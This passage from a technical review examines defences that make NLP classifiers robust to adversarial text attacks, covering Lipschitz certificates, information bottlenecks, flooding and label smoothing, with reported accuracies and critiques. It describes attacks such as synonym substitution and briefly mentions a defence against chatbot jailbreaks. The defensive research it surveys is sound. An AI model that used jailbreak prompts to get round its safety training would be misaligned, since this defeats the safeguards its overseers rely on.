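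Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with one convolutional layer on four datasets and averaged over three training runs. They used the first 1,000 test texts of each dataset, except for Fake-News, a set of long news articles, where slow competing methods limited the comparison to 50. For one edit they also tried every possible edit, which gives the exact share of texts that remain correct. For two edits they ran Charmer, a character attack from their own earlier work. The table shows, for each dataset, the norm with the highest certified accuracy at one edit:

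| Dataset and norm | Clean | Correct after every single edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits | Under Charmer, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, Euclidean | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% | 46.47% |
| SST-2, sum of absolute values | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% | 26.11% |
| Fake-News, sum of absolute values | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% | 79.33% |
| IMDB, largest coordinate | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% | 59.77% |

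On AG-News, the certificate misses more than a third of the texts that withstand every possible one-character edit. The 13.93% at two edits is below the roughly 25% that a classifier would score by assigning every text to the same topic, since the four topics are equally common.

With the best norm for each method, interval bound propagation applied at the pooling layer certified more texts than LipsLev at one edit on SST-2 (33.94%) and IMDB (61.50%). It matched LipsLev on Fake-News and certified fewer texts on AG-News (29.10%).

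LipsLev's main advantage is speed. With the Euclidean norm on AG-News, it took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit and 32 for interval bound propagation, so it was about 3,000 times faster. With the other two norms, it was about 10,000 times faster, which matches the four orders of magnitude given in the paper's abstract. The paper also claims a speedup of four to seven orders of magnitude across all datasets, but the speedup calculated from its timings is roughly three to five.

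At one edit this speed is of little benefit, since trying every edit takes half a minute and gives the exact answer. At two edits a fast bound becomes useful, because an exhaustive check of an AG-News item could involve several billion texts. On 1,000 Fake-News texts, with the sum of absolute values as the norm and a clean accuracy of 95.90%, certified accuracy was 88.93% at one edit, 75.97% at two, 24.13% at five and 4.27% at ten. With the repaired constant, the 15.83% of texts with a certified radius of at least six would certainly keep a certificate for one edit of any kind, but many of the others might lose theirs.

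Longer texts are easier to certify. On AG-News, certified texts averaged 259 characters and uncertified ones 228; on SST-2, the averages were 127 and 98. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The architecture probably contributes too. The network sums its responses over the whole text, so a longer text can have a larger margin while G stays the same.

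For short texts, a guarantee over all edits may not be desirable. "A moving film" and "a boring film" differ by two character replacements, so a classifier with a certified radius of 2 on the first must give the second the same label. Synonym lists exclude at least some such changes, but Levenshtein distance does not distinguish a typo from a new word.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared LipsLev with RS-Del, which averages the network's predictions over thousands of copies of a text, each with 90% of its characters deleted at random. RS-Del's certificates hold with 95% confidence and take one or two seconds per text. On the networks trained with the Euclidean norm, RS-Del certified 22.40% of SST-2 texts at one edit, while LipsLev certified 14.57%. On AG-News, RS-Del certified only 4.60%. The comparison probably favours LipsLev, because these networks apparently never trained on texts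 with most of their characters missing.

RS-Del's clean accuracy on IMDB was as low as 6.90% in this comparison, which casts doubt on the IMDB figures because guessing between two classes should score about 50%. The most likely explanation is that most of the first 1,000 test reviews have the same label. A classifier's score would then depend more on its bias towards one class than on its ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

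### Depth and the choice of norm

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with one to four convolutional layers on AG-News and SST-2, and both clean and certified accuracy fell as they added layers. They attribute the drop to gradient attenuation. Dividing a layer by the most it could stretch any input shrinks typical inputs more than necessary, so over several layers little of the training signal reaches the early weights. The decline was smallest with the Euclidean norm.

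They recommend the Euclidean norm, but the evidence for it is mixed. On AG-News, clean accuracy was 74.80% with the Euclidean norm, 69.63% with the sum of absolute values and 65.23% with the largest coordinate. On IMDB the order reversed, with 60.60%, 69.57% and 74.57% respectively, and certified accuracy at one edit was only 8.67% with the Euclidean norm. The Euclidean norm also slows training, because each step has to estimate the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

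### Why standard transformers have no such constant

Self-attention replaces the vector of each word with a weighted average over all the words in the text. In the standard version, the weights depend on dot products between the vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily large.

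Three words with one number each are enough to see why. Let the numbers be 0, s and −s, and let the first word, x₁, give word j a weight proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). At x₁ = 0 all three weights are 1/3 and the average is 0. Raising x₁ slightly shifts weight from −s to s, and the average rises at a rate of

1/3 + 2s²/3

This is 1 for s = 1, about 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. The output changes faster as the other words get further apart, without limit. The text is three words long in every case, so its length is not the cause.

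Keeping the inputs within a bounded range makes the constant finite, and *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) proposes controlling it through the diameter of that range. The constant then depends on the range, and in the example it grows with the square of s. Kim and colleagues instead make the constant finite over all inputs by changing the attention mechanism. Their attention weights depend on the squared distance between two projected vectors, and both projections use the same matrix. Their Euclidean bound on the constant still grows with the length N of the text, as √N log N.

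A small Lipschitz constant would not by itself certify a transformer against typos. Transformers usually read tokens, and changing one character can split a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that a certificate would therefore also need a Lipschitz constant for the tokeniser, which cuts the text into tokens. Transformers that read single characters don't need this second constant, but they are known to do poorly on tasks such as classifying IMDB reviews.

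### Transformers trained under a limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) show the drawback of a small constant most clearly in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They modified self-attention and kept the spectral norm of every weight matrix below a chosen limit during training, for example by shrinking any singular value that grew too large. This worked best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so the shrinking step can be just strong enough to cancel the growth from each update.

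A model with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare text. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. Matching the 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With a bound that large, a margin of 10 guarantees robustness only to changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to be of practical use.

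The enormous bound is a poor guide to how the model usually behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound and 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The bound multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, which assumes that one input can trigger them all at once, and real texts don't seem to do that. The constraint may therefore make a transformer more robust in practice, even though the bound is too large to prove it. Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness on images, using two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, both with about 45% clean accuracy. Under larger attacks, the classifier with a bound of 15.2 stayed more accurate than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

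A penalty called JaSMin, also from 2025, limits sensitivity locally instead. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe how it works. For each attention head, it takes the two largest attention weights of a word, p₁ and p₂, and penalises the logarithm of

p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂)

for the word where this value is highest. The value is an upper limit on how fast the attention weights respond to changes in the scores behind them. With two weights of 0.5 it is 0.5, while weights of 0.98 and 0.02 bring it down to 0.04. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making attention nearly all-or-nothing. Such attention barely reacts to small changes, but it can switch abruptly from one word to another when a substitution moves the input far enough, like the sudden drop between "perfect" and "spotless". A second version of JaSMin counters this by rewarding attention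 that spreads evenly over several words.

Luo and colleagues do not report accuracy under text attacks for JaSMin or for LipsFormer, a 2023 transformer that replaces several standard components with Lipschitz-continuous ones. Their section on certified robustness for language models covers only one method, LipsLev, which works on convolutional networks.

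## Does discarding information about the input remove what attacks exploit?

The information bottleneck trains a network to keep the parts of a text that help predict the label and discard the rest. The hope is that attackers mostly exploit details the model doesn't need. A limit on sensitivity, by contrast, restrains the model's response to every change in its input.

Let X be the text, Y its label and T the network's internal representation of the text. The objective is

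minimise −I(Y; T) + β I(X; T)

The first term rewards information about the label, the second charges for information about the text, and β sets the price.

### Predictive but fragile features

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, base their argument on an idea from image research, that some features predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change. For example, the word "perfect" is common in positive reviews, but swapping in a synonym removes it. Reversing the overall sentiment of a long review takes many more edits. If compression discards the features that are easy to change and keeps those that are hard to change, the model becomes harder to fool.

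Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, give a toy case with two input numbers. The first lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. An attacker who can shift each number by 1 flips the first sign in only 10% of cases, but can always flip the second. These are the values of the objective, in bits, for three possible representations:

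| T keeps | I(Y; T) | I(X; T) | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| Both signs | 1.00 | 1.47 | −0.85 |
| Second sign | 0.53 | 1.00 | −0.43 |

Once the model has encoded the first sign, encoding the second takes another 0.47 bits and adds no information about the label, so the objective favours discarding it. But the bottleneck classifier that Korshunova and colleagues trained on this task did not rely on the first number alone, and the simple attack on the second number still worked. They suggest that the training procedure or the approximations in the objective might be responsible.

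The toy case also favours the bottleneck, because the robust feature happens to be the more predictive. The objective doesn't measure how easily an attacker can change a feature. In a second toy task from the same paper, one robust coordinate matches the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, while 100 fragile ones are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label. The sign of the fragile coordinates' sum matches the label 99.9% of the time. That sign provides 0.99 bits of information about the label and the robust coordinate only 0.71, so if T can hold only one bit, an ideal bottleneck would keep the fragile features. Text may well resemble this second task, with many common words that are each weakly associated with one class.

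### Making the objective trainable

Neither information term can be computed directly for a large network, but the first, I(Y; T), is easier to handle. Because the uncertainty about the labels is fixed, I(Y; T) grows as the label becomes easier to predict from T, so minimising the usual cross-entropy error increases it.

The second term, I(X; T), requires noise in T. Without noise, T identifies the text as long as no two texts get exactly the same vector, so I(X; T) equals the full uncertainty about X however the network is trained. A bottleneck layer therefore outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate and draws T from the normal distribution they define, p(t | x). I(X; T) is then the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p(t | x) from p(t), the distribution of T over all texts. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another.

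Nobody knows p(t), so the variational version of the method replaces it with a simple distribution q(t), which must be the same for every text. This can only raise the average divergence, which gives an upper bound:

I(X; T) ≤ average over x of KL( p(t | x) ‖ q(t) )

The training objective becomes

minimise cross-entropy + β × KL( p(t | x) ‖ q(t) )

If q is the standard normal distribution, the penalty for each coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is 2.32 for a coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, and 0.125 for one with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1. With β = 0.1, the first coordinate adds 0.232 to the objective, so training keeps it only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than that. Otherwise the coordinate drifts towards μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the penalty is zero and the coordinate carries no information about the input.

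The noise also smooths the classifier. If T is a single number and the classifier checks whether it is positive, the probability of a positive result changes by at most 0.4/σ per unit change in μ. But replacing a word with a synonym can still change μ a lot, because this penalty, like a gradient penalty, is computed only on the training texts.

### A bottleneck on top of BERT

Zhang and colleagues placed such a layer between BERT's output and the classifier, with 100 coordinates for SST-2 and AG-News and 200 for IMDB, and set β to 0.1. They attacked the models with TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, and normally let each attack change at most 15% of the words. The results are averages over three training runs, on 1,000 texts for SST-2 and AG-News and 200 for IMDB. The figures below are shares of all test texts:

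| | SST-2 | AG-News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: BERT | 93.2% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| Clean: bottleneck | 93.3% | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| TextFooler: BERT | 25.3% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| TextFooler: FreeLB | 29.5% | 13.6% | 38.3% |
| TextFooler: SMART | 32.8% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| TextFooler: InfoBERT | 31.5% | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| TextFooler: bottleneck | 37.6% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| TextFooler: bottleneck and FreeLB | 40.4% | 70.8% | 64.3% |

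These large gains came with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and they extend to misspellings. Under DeepWordBug, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.4% on SST-2 and from 24.3% to 64.3% on IMDB. When the attacks could change any number of words, accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler was 21.1% with the bottleneck, compared with 5.6% for BERT.

The paper's claim to exceed every earlier defence is slightly overstated. Under BERT-Attack, the adversarial training method TA-VAT outperformed the bottleneck alone on AG-News (63.1% against 60.7%) and on IMDB (40.3% against 38.7%). With 200 reviews, the sampling error on IMDB is about seven points either way, so the bottleneck's lead over SMART there is also uncertain.

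Raising β on SST-2 first increased accuracy under TextFooler and then reduced it. In plots of the representations, the two classes formed separate clusters at β = 1, moved close together at β = 5 and lost their clear boundary at β = 10, where clean accuracy also fell sharply. Narrowing the bottleneck layer similarly improved accuracy under attack up to a point and then reduced it. The bottleneck worked better after a later layer of BERT than after an early one, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the later layers' more task-specific features.

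To test whether the bottleneck model had dropped fragile features, they set each word's embedding to zero in turn and recorded the change in the prediction. On adversarial sentences, words whose sentiment agreed with the label pushed the bottleneck model towards the right answer and BERT away from it. In one sentence, the bottleneck model relied on "joyless" where BERT relied on "perhaps" and "the". This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because BERT classified just 2.7% of those sentences correctly, compared with 37.1% for the bottleneck model, and a model that gets the answer right will tend to score better on this measure whatever the reason for its accuracy.

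### InfoBERT and its two regularisers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, had earlier applied the principle to individual words. Let Xᵢ be the word in position i of a text of n words, Tᵢ its vector after BERT's embedding layer, and Z the final vector that represents the whole sentence. InfoBERT is trained to

maximise I(Y; T) − nβ Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) + α Σⱼ I(Tⱼ; Z)

where the last sum covers only certain "anchored" words. To find them, the method computes the gradient of the error with respect to each word's vector and ranks the words by its length. Words with the largest gradients count as fragile, and those with the smallest, such as punctuation, as useless. On inference tasks, the anchored words are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles, or roughly ranks five to nine in a ten-word sentence. A small extra network then learns to tell anchored words from the others by how well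 they match Z, and training adjusts BERT so that the match becomes easier to recognise. The sentence vector should then depend less on words that an attacker would change.

The bottleneck term is hard to interpret literally as a limit on information. BERT's embedding layer gives different words different vectors, so Tᵢ identifies the word, and I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) stays equal to the entropy of Xᵢ unless two words end up with identical vectors. To get a penalty that training can reduce, Wang and colleagues treat each vector as the centre of a normal distribution with fixed noise. Up to a constant, their estimate then becomes the average squared distance between word vectors. Reducing it pulls all words together, including antonyms, whereas triplet training pulls only synonyms together. Later layers can also undo a uniform shrinkage by scaling their input back up.

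Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much I(Y; T) differs between clean and adversarial text. The bound falls as I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) falls, but it includes a constant that compression doesn't reduce, and it multiplies the information terms by powers of the number of possible representations. These factors are about 170 and 2,300 for BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. With three classes, the difference can never exceed 1.58 bits, so the bound is informative only if its other constants are very small.

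### Results on human-written and rule-based tests

InfoBERT's main test was ANLI, the inference problems that people wrote to fool existing models. Wang and colleagues used the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with and without FreeLB, and these are the accuracies on the test set:

| Training data | Model | Standard | InfoBERT | FreeLB | InfoBERT and FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference data | BERT | 26.5% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 28.2% |
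| Ordinary inference data | RoBERTa | 33.2% | 36.2% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Adversarial data added | BERT | 49.3% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| Adversarial data added | RoBERTa | 53.7% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 58.3% |

InfoBERT improves every pair by 0.8 to 3.6 points. In the first row, however, it raises BERT's score only slightly, leaving it well below the roughly 33% that guessing among three answers would score. Adding adversarial problems to the training data helped far more than either method.

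The bottleneck term contributes only part of the gain. In a separate comparison with BERT and ordinary data, the bottleneck term alone raised accuracy on ANLI from 26.5% to 27.7%, the anchored-word term alone raised it to 28.0%, and both together raised it to 29.2%. A version that learned the noise distribution with an extra network, which is closer to the variational method, reached 27.1% and lowered clean accuracy on MNLI by 3.6 points.

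The other test was adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering set with misleading sentences added to the passages using rules and human editors. InfoBERT raised RoBERTa's F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 72.9 to 78.5. With FreeLB adversarial training, it raised the score from 76.3 to 78.0, so combining the two methods gave a slightly lower score than InfoBERT alone. On the easier version of the set, InfoBERT raised the score from 80.6 to 84.6 without adversarial training and from 82.3 to 83.6 with it. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.00005 for this task, a thousandth of its value for RoBERTa on the inference task, so the anchored words may account for most of the gain.

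### Old adversarial texts and fresh attacks

Neither of these tests involves swapping synonyms. For that, Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler against ordinarily trained models and then gave the resulting texts to InfoBERT. On SNLI, another inference dataset, the accuracies without adversarial training were:

| Model | Texts made against BERT: standard | Same texts: InfoBERT | Texts made against RoBERTa: standard | Same texts: InfoBERT |
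|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0% | 36.7% | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| RoBERTa | 56.6% | 59.8% | 19.4% | 42.5% |

The jump from 0% to 36.7% is less impressive than it looks because the texts had been selected to fool one particular BERT model, and any other model is likely to do better on them. Ordinary RoBERTa gets 56.6% of them right without any defence. On texts made against the other architecture, where neither training method had this advantage, InfoBERT gained only 0.5 and 3.2 points. The results on MNLI show the same pattern. A second ordinary BERT with a different random seed would have been a useful control.

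*MaskPure* (2024) also distinguishes between testing on a fixed set of adversarial texts and the harder test of generating new ones against each defence. Li, Xu and colleagues ran this harder test on many defences, including InfoBERT, in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021). FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB that takes more steps and removes the limit on how far the embeddings can move, did best. Under TextFooler attacks on IMDB, accuracy was 10.3% for BERT, 19.2% for InfoBERT and 45.3% for FreeLB++. Bouri and Saoud's 2025 comparison gives nearly identical figures, but they were apparently taken from this benchmark, so they aren't a second test.

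The figures from Zhang and colleagues are a second test, and they disagree with the first:

| Dataset under TextFooler | Tested by | BERT | FreeLB | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Li and colleagues | 10.3% | 29.4% | 19.2% |
| IMDB | Zhang and colleagues | 0.8% | 38.3% | 32.2% |
| AG-News | Li and colleagues | 19.1% | 31.6% | 31.8% |
| AG-News | Zhang and colleagues | 9.1% | 13.6% | 65.0% |

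The attacks had different limits. Li and colleagues allowed changes to 10% of the words on IMDB and 30% on AG-News, considered at most 50 substitutes per word and capped the number of queries. But a difference in attack strength alone can't explain the table, because Zhang and colleagues' attack did more damage to BERT and less to InfoBERT. Either the two teams trained InfoBERT differently, or its robustness varies greatly from one attack to another. In both tests, InfoBERT did better than BERT, but on IMDB it did worse than ordinary FreeLB.

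Zhang and colleagues compare their bottleneck layer with FreeLB but not with FreeLB++, which performed best in the earlier benchmark. This is surprising because three researchers worked on both papers.

### Could the noise explain the gain?

A bottleneck layer that draws random numbers can hinder an attack without making the model more robust. Random fluctuations in the class probabilities can distort how TextFooler ranks words and picks substitutes. They can also help the attacker, since an attack may make hundreds of queries and any one of them could flip the prediction by chance.

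On images, Korshunova and colleagues found that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models. One of their classifiers of handwritten digits scored above 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing, under an attack strong enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. The attack had failed because the model's gradients didn't lead it towards damaging changes. A stronger attack, restarted from many random points, reduced accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, the best bottleneck network kept 15.8% accuracy under their strongest set of attacks, while the undefended networks fell to zero, but results varied widely between training runs. In the toy task with 100 fragile coordinates, the bottleneck improved robustness only when the model also sampled noise at test time.

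Other image studies are more favourable. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) reports that its method passes four standard checks for misleading gradients. *InfoAT* (2022), which combines a bottleneck with adversarial training, reports gains under attacks that don't use gradients.

TextFooler doesn't use gradients either, but it does need informative probabilities. Li and colleagues show this with SAFER, a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of a text. On AG-News under TextFooler, SAFER kept 31.8% accuracy when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it took a vote among their predicted labels. The underlying classifier and the clean accuracy were the same in both cases, but voting produced probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the attack couldn't use them to identify which substitutions were helping.

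That change of 47 points is larger than most of the gains in the bottleneck experiments. It doesn't prove that the bottleneck's gains are illusory, and noise during training could make a classifier smoother even if testing uses only the means. To test whether the gains are real, researchers could attack the trained model with its noise switched off, or average each query over many draws, and then check whether the model still misclassifies the successful texts on a fresh draw.

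### Later uses of the idea

More recent bottleneck work mostly addresses other threats. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024) defends chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. A small network gives each prompt token a probability of being kept, a KL penalty pulls these probabilities towards a target rate, and filler replaces the dropped tokens. *SecurityLingua* (2025) shortens the prompt before the chatbot reads it, to remove adversarial noise. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) uses information theory to make a model's outputs less useful for training a copy.

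The most similar recent method for text classifiers is PuRe, introduced in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). It finds the direction in which a text's token vectors are jointly largest and subtracts each vector's component in that direction, during both fine-tuning and use. Its stated aim is to reduce information significantly, but its training objective contains no information term, and it removes the same kind of component whether or not that component helps predict the label. Wang and colleagues report better accuracy under attack at similar clean accuracy across eight datasets. Removing further components made clean accuracy fall sharply. PuRe also computes the direction with a randomised algorithm, which they suggest may itself weaken attacks, so the question of what the noise contributes arises here too.

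## Does keeping a model from fitting its labels too closely make it more robust?

Three other objectives restrict how closely a model's probabilities can approach the labels, rather than what it can retain about its input, as a bottleneck does. They need no synonym list or adversarial texts, and they add almost no computation to training. Models trained with them appear much more robust when tested under attack. But all three objectives also change how confident the model is, and most attacks use that confidence to guide their search.

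### Three ways to loosen the fit

Flooding, which Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2020 to improve accuracy on new data, sets a floor under the training error. If J is the average error on a batch of training texts, the objective is

minimise |J − b| + b

where b is the flood level. With b = 0.1, a batch with J = 0.25 gives 0.25, and training proceeds as usual. A batch with J = 0.04 gives |0.04 − 0.1| + 0.1 = 0.16. Lowering J any further would increase this value, so training reverses and takes a step that raises J. The error ends up hovering around 0.1.

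The floor applies to the average loss over a batch, so flooding doesn't limit the model's confidence on any single text. Ten texts have an average loss of about 0.1 if the model gives every correct class a probability of 0.905, but also if it gives nine of them 0.999 and the tenth 0.37.

Label smoothing does. With K classes, it lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to 1 − α + α/K and raises the target for every other class from 0 to α/K. For two classes and α = 0.2, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1, and the error on one text is

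−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.36 at p = 0.8, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.47 at p = 0.99, so training pulls an overconfident prediction back towards 0.9.

Training-time temperature scaling divides all the scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 2 and 0 normally give the first class a probability of 0.88. With T = 10 they become 0.2 and 0, so the probability falls to 0.55 and the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.13 to 0.60. Training then pushes the scores further apart, and they must reach 20 and 0 to bring the probability back to 0.88. If the model is later run at the usual T = 1, those scores give a probability of 0.999999998, so the model fits its labels loosely only while the temperature is high.

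### Flooding-X and its rule for the flood level

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, applied flooding to BERT as a defence. Their theoretical argument starts from what happens near the flood level, where a downhill step tends to alternate with an uphill one. If ε is the step size and g is the gradient of J with respect to the model's parameters θ, the two steps together give

θ_new ≈ θ_old − (ε²/2) ∇‖g‖²

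If the loss is J = θ², the step size is ε = 0.1 and θ starts at 1, the downhill step moves θ to 0.8 and the uphill step moves it back to 0.96. The slope is slightly lower there than at 1, so repeating these steps gradually moves the model into a flat region.

That region is flat with respect to the parameters, but swapping in a synonym changes the input. The derivation also assumes that both steps use the same batch. Liu and colleagues cite image research that links flat regions to robustness. They also found that the error of their flooded BERT changed least when Gaussian noise shifted the embeddings, but this test again used random noise rather than an attack.

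A slightly different flood level can change accuracy under attack a great deal, so the choice of b matters. Liu and colleagues narrow it down with a measure they call gradient accordance:

1. Split each batch by class and compute the gradient of the error for each class separately.
2. Take the cosine of the angle between the gradient for one class in one batch and the gradient for a different class in another batch.
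3. Average these cosines over all such pairs within a stretch of training.

An update of step size ε based on one group of texts, with gradient g₁, changes the error on another group, with gradient g₂, by about −ε g₁·g₂. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6 and the update reduces the error on both groups. If the second gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the cosine is −0.6 and the update increases the error on the second group. Liu and colleagues treat a change of sign in the average cosine as the start of overfitting and take b from the training error at that point. They define overfitting as starting when the average turns negative, but contradict this when discussing their experiments, where they say it starts when the average turns positive.

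The results for BERT under TextFooler are:

| Dataset | Clean: ordinary | Clean: Flooding-X | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: flooding, b from a search | Attacked: Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.0% | 97.5% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 40.5% |
| AG-News | 94.9% | 94.9% | 20.5% | 38.8% | 42.4% |
| SST-2 | 92.7% | 93.1% | 10.8% | 26.4% | 34.9% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 90.6% | 91.8% | 5.3% | 24.8% | 27.9% |
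| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 83.8% | 88.9% | 6.4% | 15.9% | 19.9% |

Flooding never lowered clean accuracy, and an epoch on SST-2 took 272 seconds, compared with 260 for ordinary training. It also helped against other attacks, raising accuracy on SST-2 from 8.8% to 27.7% under BERT-Attack and from 41.3% to 51.7% under TextBugger.

The gap between the last two columns of the table is puzzling. Both methods minimise the same objective and differ only in b, and the search tried values 0.01 apart and kept the best. Yet Flooding-X is 8.5 points ahead on SST-2. Either accuracy under attack can change a lot when b changes by less than 0.01, or it varies a lot from one training run to the next.

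Another team tried to repeat the result and failed. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT on SST-2 with flood levels of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05. Accuracy under TextFooler was 4.9%, 7.5% and 4.1%, compared with 7.0% without flooding. They conclude that flooding alone doesn't make a model more robust. All three levels may have fallen outside the narrow range that works, but a defence this sensitive to the flood level would be hard to rely on.

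### Overfitting in adversarial training

Zhu and Rao had more success using flooding to reduce overfitting in adversarial training, where a model can learn to resist the altered texts it trained on but not new ones. They trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT, using ten attack steps on the embeddings. The error under attack soon fell to almost zero on the training texts, but it kept rising on the test texts from the early epochs.

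To find out whether the models had memorised their training data, Zhu and Rao attacked the training texts again from new random starting points. The FreeLB and TA-VAT models still classified nearly all of the texts correctly, but their accuracy began to fall when the new attack took more than the ten steps used in training. The models had adapted to the training texts and to the strength of attack used in training.

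Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of limiting complexity, did little to help. Weight decay either failed to stop the test error from rising or, at high strengths, reduced accuracy under attack. Dropout stopped the rise only at rates of 70% or more, where accuracy was poor. Flooding with b = 0.1 kept the test error under attack low for all three methods and improved accuracy under the same kind of attack on the embeddings.

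Part of the lower error may come simply from lower confidence. A misclassified text adds 2.3 to the total error if the correct class has a probability of 0.1, and 6.9 if it has a probability of 0.001, but it counts as one mistake either way. Accuracy is therefore the better test, and under TextFooler it gives a mixed picture:

| Dataset and model | Method | Without flooding | With flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
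| SST-2, BERT | FreeLB | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| SST-2, BERT | TA-VAT | 14.6% | 11.2% |
| SST-2, BERT | InfoBERT | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| AG-News, DeBERTa | FreeLB | 26.0% | 26.6% |
| AG-News, DeBERTa | TA-VAT | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| AG-News, DeBERTa | InfoBERT | 27.5% | 29.5% |

DeBERTa is a later model of the BERT family. The four gains range from 0.5 to 3.0 points, and both losses are larger. Flooding reduces overfitting to attacks on the embeddings, but little of the benefit carries over to attacks on real words.

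### Softer labels on familiar and unfamiliar text

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, tested label smoothing with α = 0.45, an unusually strong setting. With two classes, it lowers the target for the correct class to 0.775. They attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset with TextFooler, with BAE, which has a language model propose the replacement words, and with SemAttack, which also uses the model's gradients. They report the share of correctly classified texts that each attack flipped. The table converts these figures into approximate shares of all texts that BERT still classified correctly:

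| Dataset | TextFooler: ordinary | Smoothed | BAE: ordinary | Smoothed | SemAttack: ordinary | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3.3% | 10.2% | 39.4% | 42.9% | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| AG-News | 11.1% | 21.3% | 23.9% | 35.2% | 44.9% | 65.8% |
| Yelp | 0.7% | 6.9% | 43.6% | 53.6% | 6.3% | 62.4% |
| SNLI | 3.1% | 3.4% | 22.4% | 22.5% | 0.8% | 7.2% |

Clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points. Under TextFooler, α = 0.1 produced most of the gain on AG-News, but most of the gain on SST-2 required the stronger setting. Smoothing did not always help. For ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, it raised BAE's success rate on SST-2 from 60.2% to 65.0%.

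Smoothing helped less when the test texts came from a different source than the training texts. For a model trained on SST-2 film reviews and tested on Yelp reviews, it raised accuracy from 0.4% to 1.6% under TextFooler and from 3.9% to 29.4% under SemAttack. For a model trained on MR and tested on SST-2, it did not improve accuracy under TextFooler.

The study also includes an adversarial variant of label smoothing, which gives all of α to the class with the lowest current predicted probability instead of spreading it over all the classes. Suppose a four-class model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and the first class is correct. With α = 0.45, the targets become 0.55, 0, 0 and 0.45. As training raises the last class's probability, another class becomes the least likely and receives the extra weight. The results were close to those of ordinary smoothing. On AG-News, the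 variant kept about 21.0% accuracy under TextFooler and 68.8% under SemAttack.

Yang and colleagues stress that the smoothed models were less confident when an attack did fool them. On SST-2 under TextFooler, smoothing lowered average confidence in the wrong answer from 78% to 64%. But smoothing lowers confidence on every text, including those the model classifies correctly. At this strength it replaces overconfidence with underconfidence, because the model is trained to give the correct label a probability of 0.775 but is right 92% of the time.

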